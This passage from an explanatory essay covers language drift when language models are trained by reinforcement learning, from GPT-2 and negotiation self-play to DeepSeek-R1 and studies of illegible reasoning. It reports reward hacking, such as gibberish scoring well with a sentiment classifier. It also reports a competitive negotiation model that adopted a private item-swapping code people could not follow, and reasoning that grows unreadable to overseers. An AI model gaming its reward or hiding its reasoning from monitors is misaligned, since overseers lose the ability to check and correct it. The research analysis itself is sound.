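If the reward's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-trillion error is about 7 points, and a policy that learns to produce outputs with such errors one time in a thousand raises its average reward by only 0.007. If the chance of an error above t is instead 1/t², an equally rare error is a million points, and the same change in the policy raises its average reward by 1,000. The KL penalty would outweigh this gain only if its coefficient, β, exceeded 50,000.

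This probably did not cause the early failures. ROUGE cannot exceed 1, so it cannot have errors of this size, and the gibberish from GPT-2 scored only about 8 on the sentiment classifier. Almost no training run is long enough to sample a text with a probability of one in a trillion. In the example, 999 out of 1,000 texts would also still look normal. The result is a limit on what the penalty can guarantee.

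### ROUGE and sentiment rewards with GPT-2

Some researchers have returned to the early tasks with newer models. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), Cao, Shu and colleagues trained a medium-sized GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts, with ROUGE-1 as the reward. Paulus and colleagues had similarly trained a small recurrent network on ROUGE-L. Cao and colleagues were mainly interested in a second reward, for which GPT-3.5 marked flawed passages in each summary.

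This run used nearly every anchor at once. The policy began with 1,000 steps of supervised training on human summaries, then trained with PPO for only one pass through the data. The summarization settings, which Cao and colleagues list for a larger GPT-2, include a KL coefficient of 0.02, a target of 6 nats, 24 frozen layers and a length of 30 to 50 tokens. They published reward curves and preference model scores for the ROUGE-1 run but no sample summaries, so it is unclear whether the old fragments reappeared. Even if they did not, their absence could not be attributed to any single anchor.

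Results with other rewards are more informative. When Cao and colleagues trained the larger GPT-2 on a preference model's score, the score rose from 2.34 to 3.25 while ROUGE-1 fell from 34.78 to 30.81. Paulus and colleagues had found the opposite with a summarizer trained only on a reinforcement learning objective: ROUGE rose and people's ratings fell. The higher preference score in Cao and colleagues' experiment is not independent evidence of better summaries, because it was also the training reward.

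Their sentiment experiment resembles the one in which GPT-2 had written gibberish without a penalty. The reward was again a classifier's score for positive text, but this time they added a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1 and a target of 6 nats, and froze 30 layers. GPT-3.5 also gave small rewards or penalties to individual phrases. After neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 96%. Perplexity under a larger GPT-2 rose only from 11.3 to 13.8, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.85 to 0.80. Gibberish would have raised perplexity far more, so the policy had kept its grammar while training on a type of reward known to be gameable. The penalty, the frozen layers and the phrase-level rewards are all possible reasons.

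### Deal or No Deal with GPT-3.5

Facebook's negotiation game is a better test, because its newer version lacked several of the original's anchors to human language. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games, then trained the model on the dialogues with above-average scores. They repeated this process for up to ten rounds. The main experiments, as described, used no human dialogues, no frozen partner and no KL penalty. Both players changed together, the condition under which Lewis and colleagues had reported divergence from human language.

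Liao and colleagues also varied the goal. In a cooperative version, both players earn the combined total, and in a strictly competitive version, each earns its own points minus the other's.

| | Original game, before | Original game, after | Cooperative game, before | Cooperative game, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with a copy of itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Average score with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
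| Deals with a copy of itself | 6.8% | 96.4% | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Deals with people | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The scores are the best from the ten rounds. People understood the trained model well enough to make far more deals with it than before, which is evidence against a private code in these two versions. Most of the improvement came from following the rules and keeping track of the items rather than from shrewder bargaining. In the original game, the share of messages that contradicted the game or the player's own values fell from 27% to 6%, by GPT-4's count.

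In the original game, dialogues became shorter and used fewer distinct words with each round. In the cooperative game, they became longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew, probably because players gained by telling each other everything. The model and training method were the same in both games, so the change in vocabulary depended on the reward.

Strict competition led the trained model to develop a private convention. At the end of a game, it began to submit the items that the *other* player should receive instead of its own. When two copies both did this, their lists still added up correctly, so their deals counted. With people, the model failed to reach a deal in about 95% of games. This is the swapped code from the hat-and-ball example. The model's English was excellent, so a perplexity test on its messages would probably have missed the problem.

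#### Competing readings of the result

Liao and colleagues suggested that better language models may be more robust to self-play, or that ten rounds may have been too few for the players to adapt to each other's quirks. Their training method supports the second suggestion. Training on a selected share s of the model's own dialogues moves an ideal learner by −ln s nats. At most 6.8% of games qualified at the start, so the first move was at least 2.7 nats. If half of the dialogues qualified in each of the other nine rounds, those rounds would add 6.2 nats, for a total of about 9 nats over a whole conversation. Ziegler and colleagues allowed up to 10 nats for 24 tokens. Selection alone therefore applies only mild pressure, although real training on a few hundred dialogues will move the model further than this estimate.

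Smaller updates did not help. At the default learning rate, Liao and colleagues' model failed to improve and the quality of its output deteriorated sharply, so they used four times that rate. More training was not always better either, as cooperative scores with people declined before the tenth round. When they began with a model already trained on GPT-4's dialogues from the original game, its score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 in two rounds and fell to 3.6 in the third.

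GPT-3.5 was larger than Facebook's 128-unit network, and OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions. The game's software also rejected badly formed messages and ended the game with no points after five in a row. The experiment shows that two learning agents can stay understandable without a KL penalty or human dialogues, but it cannot separate the effects of pretraining, instruction training, selection and the small number of rounds.

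### The evidence for each cause

None of these experiments both removed one cause while holding the other three fixed and had people judge the grammar. The table lists the most relevant results for each cause.

| Cause | Supporting evidence | Contrary evidence | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | GPT-2 wrote gibberish without it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people disliked summaries from policies with too weak a penalty. | Gao and colleagues found no advantage over early stopping at equal KL. Liao and colleagues kept usable English without it. | A weaker penalty also lets a policy travel further in the same number of steps. |
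| Stronger pretrained model | Choshen and colleagues found that training seldom promoted unlikely words. GPT-3.5 survived self-play that had ruined a small network's English. | GPT-2 still broke down. Kiegeland and Kreutzer raised low-ranked words. Policies of two sizes peaked at the same KL. | Newer models often come with instruction training. |
| Reward that is harder to fool | ROUGE stopped improving summaries sooner than reward models did. Larger reward models delayed the peak. | Even reward models turned against human preference at large distances. | Most tests measured overall quality, which is not the same as grammar. |
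| Short or gentle training | Unpenalized policies improved before they got worse. Ten rounds of self-play left GPT-3.5 understandable. | Jaques and colleagues' unpenalized chatbots broke down despite early stopping. A lower learning rate made GPT-3.5 worse. | Step counts, step sizes and KL are hard to compare across methods. |

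## Reasoning models trained with little or no penalty, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, several developers trained strong pretrained models into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Training ran for thousands of steps with a tiny KL penalty or none. These runs had two of the four candidate causes of readable text: a capable starting model and a reward that is hard to fool. They largely lacked the penalty, and some were far too long to count as gentle training.

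### Rewards that check only the answer

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result. For a mathematics problem, the model writes its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and the program compares it with the known answer. For a coding problem, the program runs tests. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that their reward put no constraint on the reasoning itself.

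Most of these developers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives every token of answer i the multiplier

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a multiplier of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its multiplier is 3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the answers don't change the model. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, including every word of its reasoning, even any strange ones.

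### The case for removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a variant of GRPO without the KL term. It argues that a model learning to write long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so it makes little sense to hold it back. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which avoided using a reward model that the policy could learn to exploit. With this method, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B went from almost 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, compared with 30% for an ordinary GRPO run.

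The argument explains why a penalty might slow learning, but it gives no reason to expect readable text without one. The developers added their other changes one at a time and published the score after each, but they did not do the same for the KL term, so its contribution is unknown.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave a better reason for removing the penalty. In training from human feedback, the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. A program that compares two numbers is equally accurate however much the policy changes, so the penalty isn't needed for this purpose. Removing it also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to zero throughout, and their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the same contest.

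Such training did produce some degenerate text. The DAPO developers saw gibberish and repeated words in very long answers, which they traced to GRPO's practice of dividing each answer's loss by its length. This division means that training discourages each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. A multiplier of −0.58 pushes each token down by 0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but by only 0.00058 in one of 1,000. *DAPO* instead gives every token in the batch the same weight, and also subtracts up to a full point from answers that run past 16,384 tokens. Liu and colleagues independently found the same bias and removed the division by length in their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Neither remedy involved a reference model.

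### Small penalties and moving references

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that prompted much of this work, was trained with a KL penalty. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it directly from a pretrained model, without supervised examples of reasoning, and set β to 0.001. That is a twentieth of InstructGPT's value, though the two rewards are on different scales. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the 10,400 steps of training. The policy wrote 512 answers per step, more than five million in total.

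Resetting the reference makes it a moving anchor, like the one Rawlik and colleagues studied. If the policy reached its optimum before each reset, the optimum after i periods would be the same as with the original reference and a penalty coefficient of β/i. In R1-Zero's last period, the equivalent β would be about 0.00004.

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resetting the reference and lowering β are also equivalent in practice, using a reward model trained on preferences. Lowering β to β/i on a schedule worked better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference worked better still. They attribute this to the reset keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous period, which a weaker penalty toward the original model does not do.

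NVIDIA kept a penalty but reset the reference model so that it could train for much longer, a method its researchers called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that with a fixed reference, training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. NVIDIA used ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs, with β at 0.0001 (Liu, Diao and colleagues, *Scaling Up RL*, 2025). Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models without any supervised training in reasoning. Their model had already learned to write coherent reasoning, which a penalty could help preserve.

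Without a penalty, the entropy of their model's output fell sharply early in training. A penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the fall, as did a change to the clipping rule that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. They used both, but did not measure whether the penalty affected readability, so the results are evidence only about the variety of the output.

Even with the penalty, answers in the third run suddenly became much longer because the model kept repeating its answer instead of stopping. The researchers fixed this by reducing the reward for answers that did not end properly. A KL penalty is weak against repetition, as Jaques and colleagues' long chains of carbon atoms had shown.

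#### A weaker kind of penalty

GRPO also computes its penalty differently from OpenAI's systems, which subtracted β ln(π/ρ) from the reward for each token, with ρ again standing for the reference model. The formula in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* shows that GRPO's penalty adds

β (ρ/π − 1)

to the multiplier of a token that the policy has just written. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the policy now gives it 0.5. OpenAI's version pushes it down by 13β. GRPO's version pushes it down by β, and it can never push harder than that, however strange the token is.

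The term is much stronger in the opposite case. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy has cut it to 0.001, GRPO pushes the token up by 499β on the rare occasions the policy generates it. Averaged over the policy's samples, the term follows the gradient of KL(reference, policy). It therefore mainly penalizes the policy for dropping the reference model's usual words, and does less to keep out new ones. With β at 0.001 and multipliers near 1, the term can have little influence on any word that affects the answer, though it could still matter for words that don't affect the reward.

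### Why the text did not collapse

Without a penalty, GPT-2's output turned into gibberish because a sentiment classifier gave gibberish a high score. Gibberish is much less likely to earn a verifiable reward. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that writes nonsense and then guesses will be right about once in a thousand attempts. To do better, it needs reasoning that helps it find the answer. The reward therefore preserves whatever in the text helps the model do that, which may be less than a human reader needs.

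Reinforcement learning also helps because it trains on the model's own samples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) showed that when many policies would earn full reward, this kind of training tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with readable reasoning 20% of the time, correctly with strange reasoning 0.02% of the time, and incorrectly the rest of the time.

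| Policy | Accuracy | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.02% | 0 |
| Starting model, keeping only correct answers | 100% | 1.6 nats |
| Only correct answers with strange reasoning | 100% | 8.5 nats |

Discarding the wrong answers gives the nearest policy that is always correct, and that policy still produces readable reasoning a thousand times as often as strange reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, for a reward of 0 or 1, policy-gradient training converges to the nearest always-correct policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes that the possible policies form a convex set, but those of a neural network generally do not.

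The basic REINFORCE update favors common phrasing even more strongly. If the policy is a table with one raw score per text, a correct text's raw score rises on average in proportion to how often the policy writes it. In the example, the raw scores of the readable answers rise, in total, a thousand times as much as those of the strange ones. This should reduce variety but also preserve English.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, and compared it with supervised training. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated tests barely changed, while the supervised models' scores fell much more.

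To find the reason, they compared four methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own samples and two from a fixed set of answers. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own samples stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

In a stricter test on a small image-recognition task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the starting network's own outputs and trained a network on them with supervised learning. That network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The protection against forgetting came from staying close to the starting model, which reinforcement learning happened to favor. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image task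 and 71% in the language models.

These tests measured knowledge and skills, not the readability of the reasoning. The early failures also show that sampling from the policy is not enough by itself to prevent language drift. Paulus and colleagues' summarizer learned from its own samples too, but it ended up writing fragments because they kept scoring slightly higher on ROUGE. A reward capped at 1 for any correct answer creates no such pressure once the model answers correctly.

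#### Breaking ties among correct policies

In May 2026, Dymetman analyzed what a KL penalty adds when the reward is 0 or 1. Without the penalty, every policy that is always correct gets the same reward, whether it repeats one solution or uses a hundred, and whether its reasoning is readable or strange. Which of these policies training produces therefore depends on the path it takes.

The penalty breaks the tie. If the starting model is correct with probability A, the penalized optimum is correct with probability

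A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β))

With a β of 0.23, a model that starts at 10% accuracy reaches 90% at the optimum, and a β of 0.45 gives the same result for a model that starts at 50%. As β approaches zero, accuracy approaches 100%, and the optimum becomes the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which is the policy in the second row of the table above. At R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the optimum is practically identical to that policy. In theory, even a tiny penalty favors readable reasoning over equally successful strange reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy.

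Real networks may be unable to represent that optimum. Dymetman illustrated the problem with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was correct if its first and last symbols matched, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences were correct. The policy chose the last symbol based only on the middle one, so the easiest way for it to be correct was to repeat one symbol throughout. At a β of 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The same policy could have stayed much closer to the ideal mixture, but only by making more mistakes, and with a small β the objective penalizes mistakes far more than lost variety.

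A tiny penalty therefore doesn't reliably protect variety in a real model. It might protect readability better, since a network that already writes English can easily keep doing so. No one has tested this by training two copies of a model like R1-Zero, one with the penalty and one without, and comparing their reasoning.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero's reasoning did drift, becoming hard to read and sometimes switching between English and Chinese within a single solution. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the pretrained model, which had learned mostly from those two languages. The KL penalty probably did little to stop the mixing, because the original reference model could already write both languages, and after each reset the new reference model had learned to mix them.

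Mixing languages is a mild form of drift. Sullivan and Koller question whether it counts as drift at all, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. A reader who knows both languages could still follow the argument.

For its next model, R1, DeepSeek first used supervised training on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language. A solution with 10% of its words in the wrong language loses 0.1 points, while a correct answer earns 1 point. Mixing languages at that level would still increase the expected total reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The language reward also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is clear, so a string of unrelated words in the intended language would get full marks.

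*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly lowered performance. The published scores for each stage of training give context for this drop but do not isolate it. The table includes AIME, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | CNMO 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 88.1 |
| After the conversational examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 58.0 |
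| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 78.8 |

The largest drop came before DeepSeek introduced the language reward, and Guo and colleagues attributed it to the small number of conversational examples. The final model beat R1-Zero on one of these tests and lost on the other two. It had also gone through more supervised training and another round of reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show how much performance is lost by making the reasoning readable. The final R1 could still reason in English when asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

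In the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also raised PPO's limit on how much a token's probability could rise in each round from the usual 20% to 1,000%, so the probability could become 11 times as high. A lower limit had made the model perform worse, though too high a limit risked instability.

### Readable answers and unreadable reasoning

Most users of a reasoning model read its final answer, and developers train that part for human readers. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, its reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A separate reward model checked the whole response, including the reasoning, but only for harmful content. Apart from the language reward, DeepSeek did not reward the reasoning for being easy to read.

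DeepSeek used reward models in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps could lead the policy to exploit them. These models scored the parts of the text that people read and could give bad writing a low score, but they were unsafe to optimize for long. The reward for the reasoning was safer to optimize, but it didn't measure the quality of the writing.

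Besides mixing languages, these models can produce nonsensical text in their reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found during its tests. It includes the line "Ear illusions." and stray quotation marks between fragments about writing code. They also describe Jose (2025), *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, which found nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid reasoning. The models performed considerably worse when Jose removed these passages.

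Sullivan and Koller conclude that such text must mean something to the model. That is plausible, but deleting the passages could also do harm for other reasons. The model has never produced reasoning shortened in this way, and the deleted tokens may give it more computation before it answers, whatever the words are. A better test would replace each illegible passage with an equally long one from a different problem.

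Some drift also appears in the text that people read. Users complain about the idiosyncratic prose of Anthropic's Claude models, and someone has built a program to translate it into plain English. One of its examples turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." The original is awkward jargon, but unlike GPT-2's strings of adverbs, it is grammatical and a programmer could understand it.

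### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller's October 2026 paper is the most direct attempt to explain why this happens. They measure drift as KL(human language, model), where both distributions cover the reasoning and the answer together.

Their first theorem is that a verifiable reward puts no limit on this drift. To prove it, they imagine a model that always gives the best answer but precedes it with whatever reasoning humans would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but makes the drift grow without limit.

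The second theorem sets a finite limit on how far supervised training can move a model from human language. The distance between human language and the training examples is fixed, and the distance between the examples and the model cannot keep growing if the loss never rises. The limit may be very high, especially if the examples are computer logs or something else unlike ordinary prose. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

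According to the third and strongest theorem, for any limit on drift, some higher limit would allow a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without giving up performance, and suggest that it may explain why DeepSeek's language reward made its model perform worse.

The mathematics is sound, but this conclusion does not follow, because their measure also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but makes fewer mistakes:

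| Model's accuracy | Drift by Sullivan and Koller's measure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 nats |
| 99.9% | 0.37 nats |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 nats |

Drift increases without limit as mistakes disappear, even though every word of the reasoning is still one a person would write. Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They reply that on a problem people usually get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning and changed only the answers would attach correct conclusions to bad arguments. The words in those arguments would then have changed meaning.

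But a model could also write the solutions that people write, with all the wrong ones removed. Every remaining solution would be readable and correct, so the policy would earn full reward. Its drift would be infinite by Sullivan and Koller's measure, because it would never make the mistakes that people make. The standard penalty uses the other direction of KL, in which the distance is finite. If one human attempt in a thousand is correct, the distance is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

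The third theorem therefore shows that a model must stop making human errors to earn the maximum reward, but not that it must stop writing readable English. Keeping the text readable may still reduce performance in practice, as DeepSeek found, but that is a question for experiments. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the third theorem but plan to.

### A test on grade-school mathematics

Their experiments instead tested when a verifiable reward leads to more drift than supervised training. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with human solutions, and three small pretrained models: Llama (1 billion parameters), Gemma (1 billion) and Qwen (1.5 billion). They trained each model five times with DAPO and five times with supervised learning on the human solutions, for 30 runs in total.

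To measure legibility, they cut off each model's reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other language models, which saw the reasoning but not the question, then tried to guess the answer the first model would give. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even when the answer was wrong. The gap below is the area under the curve of the difference in legibility, and a negative number means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

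| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after DAPO | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility gap, checkpoints of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Before training, the models often answered the question and then invented further questions, so the table gives two starting accuracies. The two figures do not overlap, so Qwen had a correct first or last answer 61% of the time. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems and had to learn something new.

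#### Tasks the model cannot yet do

Sullivan and Koller attribute drift to training on tasks that the starting model cannot yet do. If the model can already solve a problem, training strengthens solutions that it already writes in ordinary language. Otherwise, training has to reinforce unusual behavior, and it may reinforce unusual wording as well.

This fits the results on closeness to the starting model. Suppose that on a harder question, the starting model reaches the correct answer through readable reasoning once in 100,000 attempts and through strange reasoning once in 5,000. If training keeps only the correct attempts, about 95% of them will contain strange reasoning. The successful policy closest to the starting model is then no longer a readable one. A KL penalty toward the starting model would not change this, since that model's rare successes are mostly strange.

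The drift in these small models was mild. Asked what a dog's grooming costs, a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", giving the price of the grooming as the price of the dog. In another solution, it subtracted two jewels from 25 by writing "2 - 25 = 23". The answer is right, and the model evidently used the expression for 25 minus 2. A grammar check would miss the first error because the sentence is grammatical, and it isn't designed to check equations like the second.

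Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models used their reasoning. They replaced it with reasoning of similar length from another question and measured the probability the model then assigned to its original answer. In one reinforced Llama run, this probability fell by 0.69 on average, so the text carried information the model needed.

In another test, reinforced models were given the reasoning of other runs of the same model. The Llama and Gemma runs interpreted one another's reasoning less well than the supervised runs did, with gaps of −0.17 and −0.09, while the reinforced Qwen runs did better than the supervised ones. The separate Llama and Gemma runs had apparently drifted in different directions, much as agents that invent a code from scratch can settle on any of thousands of codes. If the Llama and Gemma result also holds for larger models, a developer could not rely on a second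 model with the same training to interpret the first one's reasoning.

#### Other readings of the gaps

The legibility gaps are between models trained with reinforcement learning and models trained with supervised learning, not the original models. Supervised training on human solutions probably made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma clearer, which may explain part of the gap. The three models that did the guessing may also have seen many solutions in the style of GSM8K, which would make the supervised models' reasoning easier for them to follow. Testing the legibility of the original models would help separate these possibilities.

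The evidence linking drift to unfamiliar tasks compares one model that could already do the task with two that could not. But Qwen differs from the other two in more than starting accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models answer questions directly even without being prompted to, and suspected that the math versions were pretrained on questions paired with answers. Qwen may have stayed readable because it had already seen many worked solutions. A stronger test would give the same model both easy and hard problems.

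Sullivan and Koller used only one dataset, though they plan to add more, and their models were far smaller than those whose reasoning has become illegible. They did not train any model with a KL penalty, so their results suggest when drift is likely without the penalty, but not how much of it a penalty would have prevented.
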